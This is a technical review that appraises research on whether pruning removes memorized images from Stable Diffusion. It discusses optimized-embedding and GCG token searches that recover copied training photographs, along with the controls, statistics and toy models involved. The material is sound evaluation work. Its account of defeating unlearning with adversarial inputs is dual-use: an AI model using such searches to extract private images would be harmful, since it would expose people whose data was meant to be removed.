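Kowalczuk and colleagues got a similar result in Stable Diffusion v2.0, on a filtered set of 32 images that the model clearly copied. NeMo's default settings did not stop the copying, so the researchers changed the thresholds to select more neurons. This reduced the share of images copied to 0.06, or two images, but 50 steps of search raised it to 1.00. For Wanda, the search raised the share from 0.00 to 0.53, or 17 images.

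Some of the scores in v2.0 are odd. After NeMo, the recovered images had a median score of 0.87 against the training images, while images generated from the captions in the unpruned model had reached only 0.77. The search evidently does more than reverse the pruning, since it can find inputs that reproduce a photograph more closely than its caption does. After Wanda, the recovered images scored 0.70 against the training images but only 0.19 against the unpruned model's outputs. The paper does not explain this difference, which is hard to understand if both sets are copies of the same photographs. The exact figure for Wanda in this model therefore deserves little weight.

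For template images, Kowalczuk and colleagues scored the foreground and background separately, using the segmentation approach of Di and colleagues. These are the memorization rates on Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Model and input | Whole image | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, captions | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| NeMo, captions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NeMo, after search | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
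| Wanda, captions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Wanda, after search | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Unpruned, images never memorized, after search | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

After the search, the pruned models matched the training images more often than the unpruned model had with captions. This is probably because a template caption produces variations on a picture, while the search targets one training image. The optimized embedding may be supplying some of the details that vary. Running the same search on the unpruned model and scoring the regions would show how much of the increase comes from the embedding, but the comparison does not include this test.

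Another table in the paper seems to contradict these results. It shows NeMo's template rate falling from 0.15 to 0.12 over 50 steps, even though the median score against the training images rises from 0.23 to 0.55. The template rates in this table probably measure similarity to the unpruned model's output rather than to the training images, since the unpruned model's own rate is 1.00.

### Deleting more weights

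Wanda may have deleted too few weights. If certain weights hold the images, deleting more of them should eventually make the search fail, though it would also damage other pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by raising the share of deleted weights from 1 to 10 percent and repeating the search at each step.

They measured the damage with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features. If the real pictures' vectors have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated ones have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

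$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower is better. The researchers used 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, on which the unpruned model scores 14.44.

| Weights deleted | Median SSCD after search | Memorization rate after search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 16.86 |
| 2% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 18.17 |
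| 3% | 0.65 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| 4% | 0.62 | 0.17 | 23.07 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 25.53 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 37.34 |

The search eventually fails, but by then the model draws noticeably worse pictures. To test related subjects, Kowalczuk and colleagues had a language model write ten paraphrases of each memorized caption. After 10 percent pruning, the CLIP similarity between pictures and prompts was 0.33 for these paraphrases, compared with 0.37 for verbatim prompts. The FID between pictures made before and after the pruning was 80.70. For example, the model lost some of its ability to draw a woman for prompts resembling the caption of a memorized podcast cover.

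That second FID probably overstates the harm. A paraphrase that keeps the caption's keywords may well make the unpruned model copy the training image, in which case some of the measured change comes from removing those copies, which is the purpose of the pruning. Kowalczuk and colleagues' own remedy, which retrains the whole model, scores 49.2 on the same test and slightly improves the FID on COCO.

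The memorization rate also makes the decline look steeper than it is. As the share deleted rises from 1 to 3 percent, the median score falls only from 0.76 to 0.65, but the rate drops by more than half because many images move from just above the threshold to just below it. A longer search might bring some of them back above it, since going from 50 to 100 steps with 1 percent deleted raised the rate from 0.73 to 0.86.

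A better benchmark for removal is the search's score on images the model never memorized. In the unpruned model, the median for these images is 0.48 after 50 steps. Memorized images still score above that at 5 percent pruning (0.56), but fall below it at 10 percent (0.40). Pruning that many weights would presumably lower the scores for unmemorized images too, but the results don't include a search for them in the pruned models.

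Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that the weights Wanda deletes also encode ordinary concepts, so removing the photograph damages those as well. This is a fair reading of the results, but it does not show that storage is spread out. Wanda deletes ten percent of the weights in one type of layer, the second linear layers of the feed-forward blocks. In Stable Diffusion v1, these layers have about 50 million weights in total, so the deletion covers about five million in a network of around 800 million. The images could be concentrated in those five million weights even if the same weights also encode other things. The damage is therefore evidence against the claim that a small edit can remove an image without other harm, but it leaves open whether a small fraction of the model's weights holds the image.

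It is also possible that any model this badly damaged would fail to reproduce a particular photograph, almost regardless of which weights were deleted. To test this, one could delete random weights from the same layers until the FID is equally bad, and then run the search. If the photographs still came back, the weights pruned with Wanda would have some special connection to them. Otherwise, we would learn little from the experiment about where the photographs are stored. Like Chavhan and colleagues before them, Kowalczuk and colleagues report no random-pruning control.

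The July version states that removing a single image completely takes about 10 percent of the weights. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the researchers chose the weights using the whole list of memorized prompts. When they chose weights for each caption separately, still at 1 percent, the rate after the search fell from 0.73 to 0.46. This may mean that the weights selected for a particular image matter more to that image, which would be mild evidence for locality. Larger selections could also explain the difference, since the comparison doesn't include the number of weights in each. Nobody has published the full curve for weights chosen one image at a time.

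Other changes to Wanda made less difference. Choosing the weights using all 50 denoising steps instead of the first ten lowered the rate after the search to 0.59. Choosing them using ten randomly picked captions left it at 0.71. With the original captions and no search, the ten-caption version had a rate of 0.01 across the verbatim prompts, which supports Chavhan and colleagues' claim that the pruning carries over to captions that weren't used to choose the weights.

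### Repeating NeMo

NeMo has no setting for the share of neurons to switch off. Kowalczuk and colleagues first tried a stricter stopping threshold, 0.288 instead of 0.428, which left the rate after the search at 0.88. They then worked in repeated rounds. In each round, they searched for an embedding that brought the image back, ran NeMo on it, and switched off the neurons NeMo found along with all the earlier ones.

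After five rounds, a new search still gave a rate of 0.99. Without a new search, the rate fell from 0.18 in the first round to 0.00 by the fourth. Each round therefore suppressed the inputs already found, and the next search found others.

This is strong evidence against NeMo as a removal method, but it tells us less about storage than the Wanda experiment does. NeMo only changes value layers in the down and middle blocks, so the rest of the network stays the same even after many rounds. NeMo also sometimes stopped detecting memorization after several rounds, although the search could still produce copies. If an embedding passes NeMo's check on the first denoising step, NeMo finds nothing to switch off. A better detector might have continued for more rounds.

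In the July version, Kowalczuk and colleagues also write that repeated pruning with NeMo degrades the model substantially, but their numbers for this experiment do not show it. They report no FID for the repeated version, and the score for how well pictures match captions stays at about 0.34. In the caption for the sample pictures, they say only that quality "seems to degrade a bit" after five rounds.

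### Typed prompts and open weights

DoRI can set the embedding to any values, including ones that no text would produce. To test whether typed prompts could also bring the images back, Kowalczuk and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk, an existing attack on models that have undergone concept unlearning. It minimizes the same loss as DoRI, but over prompts made of real tokens. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually, so the researchers used an optimizer called GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, tries them, and keeps the best one. After pruning with NeMo or Wanda, none of the prompts found by the attack reproduced a memorized image.

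This failure is only weak evidence that no such prompt exists. Searching over tokens is much harder than searching over continuous numbers, so GCG may miss prompts that work. Running it on the unpruned model, where at least one working prompt certainly exists, would test whether it can find one. The description of the experiment doesn't include this check, any success rates or the number of steps. Working prompts did exist after NeMo, since some of the original captions still produced copies.

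The result is still fairly encouraging, especially for Wanda, if a company runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text, because users then can't enter the embeddings that defeat pruning. Ordinary rewordings of a caption, or stock phrases like those Yarkoni and colleagues tried, would be a bigger risk to the company than DoRI. Testing many such prompts on the pruned model would reveal more about the risk than another attempt with GCG.

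If the weights are open, anyone who has the training image can run the search. They need the image because it is part of the loss. DoRI therefore can't reveal a photograph to someone who has never seen it, but it lets someone who has the photograph check whether the model can still reproduce it, as a person who had asked for its deletion might want to do. Anyone with a copy could also publish the optimized embedding, which would let everyone who had downloaded the pruned model generate the picture. How far that reproduction could be attributed to the model depends on how much of the picture comes from its weights rather than from the 59,136 numbers in the embedding.

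## Could the search be creating the image?

Because DoRI's loss includes the target photograph, every step of the search passes some information about the photograph into the embedding. After enough steps, the embedding might describe the photograph in full, and the pruned model would only be drawing what the embedding specifies. In that case, we couldn't infer from the recovered photograph what the pruning left in the weights.

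### Room for a whole picture

The embedding contains 59,136 numbers, 3.6 times the 16,384 in the compressed image, so it is certainly large enough to specify the image. But the network might ignore most of what an embedding could carry, so Kowalczuk and colleagues tested the search on 100 ordinary photographs from COCO. They ran it for 1,000 steps on each photograph and generated five pictures from each embedding. The model reproduced all the photographs with scores above 0.7, and the copies were almost perfect. The researchers accept that if the search can make the model generate any image, its success alone can't show that NeMo and Wanda merely hide memorized images.

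The 50-step limit is meant to rule this out, but it restricts the effort of the search much more than the information in the embedding. Even the first step moves each of the embedding's 59,136 numbers up or down according to its gradient, and each of these two-way choices depends on the target image. Only an experiment can show whether so short a search can make useful choices for an image the model has not memorized.

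### Memorized images come back sooner

Kowalczuk and colleagues compared how many steps the search needed to succeed on different kinds of image, using about 100 of each. It needed around 10 steps for verbatim memorized images and about 500 for COCO photographs. The researchers also tested images that Stable Diffusion had generated from COCO captions. These should be the easiest targets among images the model has not memorized, because at least one input is known to produce each of them, but they still took up to 200 steps.

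NeMo had lost most of its effect by 10 steps, so that figure fits it much better than Wanda. With Wanda, the median score didn't pass 0.7 until between 25 and 50 steps. That is still far fewer than the 200 or 500 steps for other images, but the gap is much smaller. The pruned models are also a better guide here. In an unpruned model, a search that starts from a memorized image's caption already has an embedding that produces the image, so its speed means little.

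Another possible explanation for the gap is that memorized images are simpler. Many are podcast covers or product photographs, which may take less information to specify than the cluttered everyday scenes in COCO. One result could support this. Pictures that the model generated from template prompts took the search a handful of steps to reproduce, nearly as few as verbatim images. This may be because they contain memorized layouts, or because a phone case on a plain background is easy to describe. Searching for podcast covers and phone cases that were never in the training data would help separate the two explanations.

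Some evidence counts against the simplicity explanation, though. When Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to stop it from copying, the same 50-step search recovered only 2 percent of the verbatim images. The photographs were as simple as before, so their simplicity can't be the only reason the search succeeds after pruning. But the fine-tuning trained the model specifically against embeddings of this kind, which might have made the search fail even for photographs the model could otherwise have produced.

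### Limiting the size of the embedding

The norm of the embedding (its length as a vector) also differed, staying low during the search for memorized images but rising sharply for ordinary images before the model produced a copy. Some of this rise may reflect the longer search, but it suggested that rejecting any embedding much larger than those of real prompts could exclude false successes without counting steps.

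To find a sensible limit, Kowalczuk and colleagues computed the embeddings of 400,000 COCO captions. The norms clustered tightly around 250, with a standard deviation of about 2. An optimizer working on real tokens managed to push the norm down to 220 and up to 280. The researchers then repeated the search with a cap of 280. Whenever a step took the embedding past the cap, the program shrank it back:

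$$y \leftarrow y\cdot\frac{280}{\|y\|_2}$$

The search could still reproduce ordinary images, but needed about 2,000 steps instead of 500. With the embedding capped at 220, the search needed 10,000 steps for ordinary images but still reproduced memorized ones within 50, even after pruning. The researchers concluded that constraining the embedding was probably futile, and kept the limit on steps.

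The cap's failure makes sense because the cap restricts only the vector's length. The direction can still vary in tens of thousands of ways, which leaves plenty of room to specify a picture. The capped searches strengthen the case that memorized images are different, since the gap grew from roughly 50-fold to at least 200-fold with the tighter cap. But they don't provide a limit that works regardless of how long someone searches.

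### How much one copy proves

A recovered copy is weaker evidence of memorization if the same search often succeeds on images the model has not memorized. In the detailed results from Kowalczuk and colleagues, this false-positive rate is 0.02 after 50 steps, 0.08 after 100 and 0.25 after 150. The paper's main table gives 0.00 for 50 steps. The discrepancy matters because a single copy would be conclusive only if the rate were zero.

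Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Call an image "retained" if the pruning did not remove it, even if it suppressed the copies. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{retained}\mid\text{copy})}{P(\text{not retained}\mid\text{copy})}=\frac{P(\text{copy}\mid\text{retained})}{P(\text{copy}\mid\text{not retained})}\times\frac{P(\text{retained})}{P(\text{not retained})}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the search that the image was retained, and the fraction before it is the strength of the evidence. The false-positive rate can serve as an estimate of the chance of a copy when the image is not retained. For retained images, the chance of a copy is at least the success rate across all the memorized images, because any images that pruning did remove would lower that average. For Wanda at 50 steps, the ratio of these two chances is therefore at least 0.73 / 0.02, or about 37.

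| Steps | False-positive rate | Strength of one copy, NeMo | Strength of one copy, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 50 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 13 | 11 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a photograph survived Wanda. A copy found after 50 steps should raise that estimate to about 80 percent, but one that took 150 steps should raise it to only about 29 percent.

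These ratios are uncertain. If the false-positive rate comes from 100 images, like the sets in the comparison of speeds, then 0.02 means two copies, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. At the upper end, the ratio for Wanda at 50 steps would drop to about 10. Kowalczuk and colleagues also seem to have run the control on the unpruned model instead of the pruned one, because the rows for ordinary images list the unpruned model's FID. A pruned model is probably harder to steer toward an arbitrary picture, which would make the true false-positive rate lower and the evidence stronger, but nobody has measured that rate. The control searches also started from captions, so there is no matching rate for the searches that started from random numbers.

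The results are more convincing for the whole group than for any single image. If $m$ is the success rate on memorized images and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of images retained is at least

$$\frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

After Wanda pruning, this gives an estimate that 72 percent of the images survived with a 50-step search and 88 percent with 150 steps. Each copy is weaker evidence after a longer search, but the estimate rises because the success rate increases by more than false positives can explain. If the false-positive rate measured on ordinary images roughly holds for memorized ones, most of the verbatim images survived the one-percent pruning.

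The evidence is weaker for template images. The search also recovered the foreground of 7 percent of images that were not memorized, so the evidence from one recovered foreground has a strength ratio of only about 5 after NeMo and 3 after Wanda. These are minimum values, and the true ones may be much higher because of false entries in the template list. The results for Stable Diffusion v2.0 include no search on ordinary images, so the ratio can't be calculated for that model.

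Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that the search might also help show whether an image was in the training data. This would be risky for images picked at random, because memorization is rare. If one photograph in a thousand is memorized, running a 50-step search on each of a thousand photographs would find that one and produce about 20 false alarms. It would also miss nearly all the training photographs that the model had not memorized.

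### Text that fits in one vector

Researchers have directly studied how much an optimized input to a language model can carry. A language model turns each input token into a vector, and anyone with the weights can replace those vectors with any others. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector in front of a text, froze the model, and optimized the vector until the model predicted the text correctly. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B predicted passages of up to 1,568 tokens with 99 percent accuracy, although the researchers gave it the correct preceding text at each position when they scored it.

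Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text fits in a vector, using old books that were probably in the training data, fan fiction published after the models' release, and lists of random words. The maximum length was 1,568 tokens for both the books and the fan fiction, and 792 for the random words. The model can predict many words of ordinary prose by itself, so the vector has less to supply. Measured in bits, the vector's contribution was much more similar across the three kinds of text, at about 4,900, 4,800 and 4,500 bits respectively. A vector seems to hold a roughly fixed amount of information, and the length of the text that fits depends on how much of it the model can already predict.

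The books were no easier to reproduce than the fan fiction. A model can train on a book without memorizing it, so this result doesn't show that memorization makes no difference. A memorized passage should need very few bits from the vector, perhaps just enough to identify it. But the experiment does show that a frozen model can reproduce a long text it has never seen if an optimizer chooses the input. Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and DoRI optimizes 77 at once. Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

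In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the objection to unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain information. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented writers. Because the writers are invented, a model released before TOFU could not have seen the answers. They compared that model with a copy fine-tuned on TOFU and with further copies, each treated with one of seven unlearning methods. For each answer, they added optimized vectors to the question and counted how many it took to make the model produce the answer.

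For Llama 2, the average was 3.07 vectors in the model that had never seen the answers, 2.95 in the model trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning. None of the differences was statistically significant. In a separate test, one vector could make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten could make it produce more than 400. Chen and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind are too powerful to test whether unlearning worked.

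The conclusion applies to DoRI only in part. The number of vectors was a crude measure, because Chen and colleagues doubled it after each failed search, and the standard deviations were about as large as the averages. The model that had trained on the answers should have needed far fewer vectors than the one that had not, but it needed almost as many. In DoRI, the number of steps does separate memorized images from ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues also allowed up to 3,000 steps, 60 times DoRI's limit, and with that many steps DoRI can reproduce ordinary photographs too. A shorter search might have distinguished their models. Still, their experiment included a model that never saw the material, which the work on diffusion models lacks.

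### Memorization as compression

Memorization can also be defined in terms of compression, as *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) does for language models. If a short input makes a model produce a much longer text, the input can't have contained the whole text, so the rest must have come from the model. If the input has to be as long as the text, the result shows little about what the model has stored.

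A caption that reproduces a training photograph is excellent evidence that the model memorized it. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens and a prompt has room for 75 of them, so a prompt can hold less than 1,200 bits, which is far too little for the details of a photograph. When a caption makes the model reproduce one nearly pixel for pixel, whatever the starting noise, most of those details must come from the weights.

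DoRI's embeddings offer no such guarantee. At 16 bits per number, an embedding could hold nearly 950,000 bits. The network can't use all of that, but a small share might be enough. For the book texts, each single vector for Llama-3.2-1B contributed about 2,100 bits, or 6 percent of its theoretical maximum. If a diffusion model could use the same share of its text embedding, it would get about 60,000 bits, roughly the size of a heavily compressed JPEG. The two kinds of model are very different, so this is only a rough indication that the embedding could supply a recognizable picture by itself.

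This also affects how to interpret the failed search for typed prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues consider a search restricted to real tokens too narrow for a privacy test, which should look for the worst case. That is reasonable for finding out what an attacker could do with open weights. For finding out what the weights contain, though, a working prompt made of real tokens would be much better evidence than a working embedding, because so little of the picture could be in the prompt.

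A search between the two could adjust only one of the 77 vectors, which has 768 numbers, or round every number to a few possible values. If memorized images still came back after pruning and ordinary ones did not, even with unlimited steps, the result would be much harder to attribute to the embedding. Limiting the norm was an attempt at this kind of restriction, but it hardly reduces how much information an embedding can carry.

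### A model that never saw the photograph

A proper test of removal requires a second Stable Diffusion model, trained without the photograph and its duplicates but otherwise trained and pruned in the same way. Running the same search on both models would show how much of the search's success depends on memorization of that photograph. One control model could serve for all 112 verbatim images, since the developers could leave them all out of its training data.

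Wanda would use the same captions to select which weights to prune in the control model. NeMo would probably find no neurons to switch off, because the captions would not trigger copying in that model, so the control model could be used unpruned. The obstacle is the cost of training the control model.

The existing controls cover parts of this comparison. The COCO photographs show how hard it is to steer the model toward an arbitrary picture, and the generated pictures show how hard it is for pictures the model can already produce. The fine-tuned model shows that the search can fail on the memorized photographs. Given these controls, the embedding is very unlikely to supply the whole picture for NeMo, where most copies return within 10 steps. That explanation is still the less likely one for Wanda, but recovery is slower and the copies are less exact, so it is more plausible than for NeMo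 that the embedding supplied part of the picture.

An easier version of the missing control would use planted memories like those of Chavhan and colleagues, because the model was not trained on the pictures in that form before fine-tuning. Researchers could delete the same weights from the models before and after fine-tuning, then run DoRI on both. Hong and colleagues' doubts about planted memories would still apply, but the experiment would at least measure the false-positive rate on the planted pictures in a pruned model.

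Either version should report the success rate at many search lengths, because a single cutoff can hide a difference in how many steps each model needs. If the pruned model needed 50 steps to produce a photograph and the control needed 500, the pruning would have left some memory of the photograph in the model. If both needed 500, the pruning would have removed that memory, even though a long enough search could make either model produce the photograph.

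## Comparing triggers, activations and selected weights

Even if the copies recovered with DoRI come from the model's weights, different embeddings could retrieve the same stored information or separate copies of it. To investigate this, Kowalczuk and colleagues compared many triggers for one memorized image, the activations each trigger produces, and the weights NeMo and Wanda select for each trigger. They found that all three varied widely and concluded that memorization is not local in the embedding space, the activations or the weights.

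Some of this variation would appear even in a network that stores each image in a single place. Two toy networks show why, and what kind of experiment could distinguish local from distributed storage.

### One store or two

Each toy network takes two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and outputs three pixel values. Both have memorized the photograph (9, 2, 5), whose caption is the input (1, 0). In the one-store network, two entrance units pass $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a single store unit, which adds them. Weights of 9, 2 and 5 then turn the sum into pixel values. In the two-store network, each entrance unit feeds its own store unit, and each store unit has its own weights of 9, 2 and 5. The output is the sum of the two stores' pixel values.

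Now switch off entrance 1, roughly as NeMo would. The caption then produces (0, 0, 0) in both networks. Next, search for another trigger, starting from (0, 0). The squared error against the photograph is

$$(9y_2-9)^2+(2y_2-2)^2+(5y_2-5)^2 = 110\,(y_2-1)^2$$

At the starting point, the slope in $y_2$ is −220, so one step with a step size of 1/220 leads to (0, 1), where the network produces the photograph again. This happens in both networks because both multiply (9, 2, 5) by $y_2$ when entrance 1 is off. No search over inputs could distinguish the two networks.

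Deleting a store does distinguish them. To test this, we turn entrance 1 back on, zero the three weights that carry the caption's signal to the pixels, and enter the trigger (0, 1).

| Change to the network | Input | One-store output | Two-store output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), the caption | (9, 2, 5) | (9, 2, 5) |
| Entrance 1 off | (1, 0), the caption | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Entrance 1 off | (0, 1), from the search | (9, 2, 5) | (9, 2, 5) |
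| Store behind entrance 1 deleted | (0, 1), from the search | (0, 0, 0) | (9, 2, 5) |

In the one-store network, no input can now produce the photograph. The equivalent experiment in a real model would be to find the parts of the network that one trigger needs after the text has entered, delete them, and test a trigger that wasn't used to choose them.

Comparing activations can also tell the networks apart, but only at the stores. At the entrances, the triggers (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce different activations in both networks. At the stores, each trigger produces a 1 in the one-store network, but the two triggers activate different units in the two-store network.

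Wanda comes closer than NeMo to deleting a store, but most verbatim images still came back. This is evidence against a single store that lies wholly within the deleted weights. There could still be a single store if it lies elsewhere, or if Wanda damaged it without destroying it.

### Triggers all over the embedding space

To compare triggers, Kowalczuk and colleagues took one memorized image and optimized 100 random Gaussian embeddings for the usual 50 steps each. All 100 then made the model replicate the image, with SSCD scores above 0.7. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbors together. These triggers were scattered as widely as the random starting points, and almost all stayed close to where they began.

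They also measured the distance between each pair of embeddings. To their surprise, the triggers were farther apart than either the random starting embeddings or the embeddings of ordinary captions. A second experiment starting from 100 ordinary LAION captions gave similar results, although those embeddings had to move farther before they triggered the image.

If "local" means that the triggers for an image lie close together, this is strong evidence that memorization is not local. The comparison covers only one image, but searches that started from random numbers also recovered most of the verbatim images from the pruned models, so the result probably holds for other images too.

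The distances could still hide something that all the triggers share. Let $a$ and $b$ be two starting points, and $u$ and $v$ the changes that the search makes to them. The new squared distance is

$$\|(a+u)-(b+v)\|^2=\|a-b\|^2+\|u-v\|^2+2\langle a-b,\;u-v\rangle$$

Any change that $u$ and $v$ share cancels out in $u-v$, and any difference between them makes the middle term positive. The last term should be comparatively small if the changes depend little on the starting points, since unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with 59,136 dimensions. The spread of the triggers is therefore less surprising than it seems, because the search would have to pull the embeddings systematically toward one another to prevent it.

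For example, suppose the image appears whenever an embedding has a component of at least 10 along one direction. A random embedding's component in that direction usually lies between −2 and 2, so the search must add about 10. Two random embeddings are typically about 344 apart, and adding the same vector to both leaves that distance unchanged. The triggers would therefore look as scattered as random embeddings, even though their component along that one direction would separate them from other embeddings.

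A simple test would be to average the changes made in the 100 searches, add the average to a new random embedding, and see whether the image appears. If it did, the triggers would share a direction even though they lie far apart. A developer might then be able to mitigate the memorization by blocking that direction where the text enters the network.

Scattered triggers may not be unique to memorized images. A long enough search can also find embeddings that make the model produce an ordinary photograph, and such embeddings may be spread throughout the space as well.

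### Different activations for the same image

The second comparison uses a measure that Kowalczuk and colleagues call discrepancy. For a set $Y$ of $N$ embeddings, it is

$$D(Y)=\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\|h(y_i)-h(y_j)\|_2^2$$

where $h(y)$ is the list of activations in one layer at the first denoising step. The starting noise is the same for every embedding, so only the text input varies. An exact average would divide by $N(N-1)$ instead, but with 100 embeddings this changes the result by only about 1 percent.

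They calculated the discrepancy in activations among the 100 triggers of one image and among 100 captions that belong to different memorized images. If an image had a characteristic pattern of activations, the discrepancy should be lower for its triggers than for the captions. In the value layers, where NeMo works, the discrepancy was about the same for both sets. In the feed-forward layers, where Wanda works, it was slightly lower for the triggers but still large.

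The value-layer result adds little to the first comparison. A value layer multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix, so the difference between two sets of activations is

$$y_iW_V-y_jW_V=(y_i-y_j)W_V$$

The noise, the partly formed picture and the rest of the network don't affect the values these layers produce. Different embeddings will give different values unless the matrix discards the difference. Since the triggers started as random numbers and ended up even farther apart, large differences in these layers are almost inevitable.

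The comparison set is also a poor match, because its embeddings come from captions and share a common structure, which the triggers lacked when they started as random embeddings. A fairer test would start from 100 random embeddings and optimize each one for a different memorized image. Both sets would then consist of optimized random embeddings, so any remaining gap in discrepancy would be easier to attribute to the images.

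Even with a better comparison set, the measure would probably miss the kind of locality NeMo found. The first value layer has 320 neurons. If four of them, the median number NeMo found for a verbatim image, responded identically to every trigger while the other 316 varied as before, the discrepancy would fall by only about 1 percent. This assumes that all the neurons normally vary by similar amounts.

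In an appendix, Kowalczuk and colleagues extend the comparison to the query, key, value and fully connected layers around self-attention and cross-attention, and to the convolutional layers. They find high discrepancy among the triggers' activations in all of these layers, and conclude that "locality is not present in any layer". But in layers that work directly on image features, such as the queries in self-attention, activations differ significantly more between captions for different images than between triggers for the same image, and this gap widens deeper in the network.

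They consider this gap unsurprising, since a model generating different pictures should have different activations. But the one-store network would also produce this gap, because its signals enter by different routes and then converge. The two-store network would show some convergence too, because both of its stores produce the same photograph. The rough structure of a memorized image is already visible in the output of the first denoising step, so similar activations in the last layers may only reflect similar output. The discrepancy scores can't show whether the triggers converge before the network starts to generate the picture, which is the important question.

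The appendix's conclusion is therefore too strong. The researchers are more cautious in the limitations section, where they accept that self-attention or convolutional layers might show signs of locality.

### Which weights the methods select

The third comparison asks whether a pruning method selects the same weights for different triggers. If $S(y)$ is the set it selects in one layer for the embedding $y$, the agreement between two embeddings is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the combined set:

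$$A(y_i,y_j)=\frac{|S(y_i)\cap S(y_j)|}{|S(y_i)\cup S(y_j)|}$$

Agreement between two sets of selected weights ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. For triggers of the same image, Wanda's average agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6. Agreement was similar for captions of different memorized images, and Kowalczuk and colleagues concluded that neither method can consistently identify the weights responsible for an image.

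Two sets of equal size have an agreement of 0.6 when they share 75 percent of their members, and 0.3 when they share 46 percent. Two random selections of one percent of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005. That is too low a benchmark for Wanda, because its selections would overlap somewhat in any case. Wanda scores each weight partly by its size, which is the same for every embedding.

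Captions for different images are a more useful benchmark. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the weights Wanda selects agree about as much across these captions as across triggers for the same image. This counts against the idea that each image has its own small set of weights that Wanda can find, since triggers for the same image should then agree more. But it is also what we would expect if memorized images share the same weights, as Chavhan and colleagues claimed. As in the earlier study, there is no comparison with ordinary captions, so we can't tell whether the shared weights are specific to memorization.

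NeMo's high scores are partly an artifact, because a pair of embeddings counts as full agreement in a layer when NeMo selects no neurons there for either one. If it selects none for 90 percent of the embeddings, 81 percent of pairs score 1, and the average is above 0.8 even if the remaining embeddings have no neurons in common. Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that NeMo selected no neurons in three of the seven layers. Most of the neurons it did select were in the first layer, where agreement was lowest.

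The lower agreement in that first layer may also reflect NeMo more than the model. NeMo looks for neurons whose activity is unusual compared with ordinary captions, and an embedding that began as random numbers is probably unusual in many ways unrelated to the image. Its selection can also depend on the order in which it tests neurons. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite their repeated pruning experiment as further evidence, because NeMo found different neurons after they had switched off the earlier ones. However, NeMo can't select a neuron again for stopping the copying once its output is already zero, so each new round had to find different ones.

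They also compared the two methods. NeMo found neurons in four of its seven layers, whereas Wanda found weights in every layer it examined. In the abstract, they present this inconsistency as one of three signs that memorization is not local. But NeMo selects only from value layers and Wanda only from feed-forward layers, so no weight could appear in both selections. Wanda also considers the top one percent of weights for every output, which makes it likely to find some in every layer. Both results could be correct for the same image if its signal enters through the neurons NeMo found and later passes through the weights Wanda found. Showing that the methods disagree would require applying them to the same layers.

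### A shared "spiky" state

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that memorized images produce "spiky" activations, with a few very large values. Citing this result, Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that triggers are so common because the text embedding doesn't need to be exact, as long as it steers the model toward that internal state.

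Zhang and colleagues began with a two-layer network that removes noise from an image $x$:

$$f(x)=W_2\,[W_1^\top x]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign mean that the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that it has at least as many hidden units as there are training images, and that the images, treated as vectors, all point away from one another. The researchers proved that training then has a solution in which each image occupies its own column of the weights:

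$$W_1=W_2=(r_1x_1,\;\ldots,\;r_nx_n,\;0,\;\ldots,\;0)$$

Here $r_i$ is only a scaling factor. When the network receives a noisy copy of image $i$, hidden unit $i$ activates while the others stay near zero, and its outgoing weights produce the image. For an image vector of length 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, $r_i$ is about 0.98 without weight decay, and the output is about 0.96 times the original image.

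When there are far more images than hidden units, the columns instead capture general features of groups of images, and several units respond to each image. A network trained on a mixture of duplicated and other images can give each duplicated image its own column and use the remaining columns for general features of the rest. This fits the importance of duplicated training images for memorization in Stable Diffusion.

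In this theory, one unit's weights contain the whole photograph. Storage is therefore about as local as it could be, which makes the theory an odd source to cite against locality. But the network could also split a column among several units and compute the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on five photographs of faces reached the one-column solution with each of three common optimizers. When the images overlapped more, the network learned building blocks for them instead of storing each image in its own column. Stable Diffusion has many layers and an enormous training set, so we can't infer from the theory which arrangement it uses.

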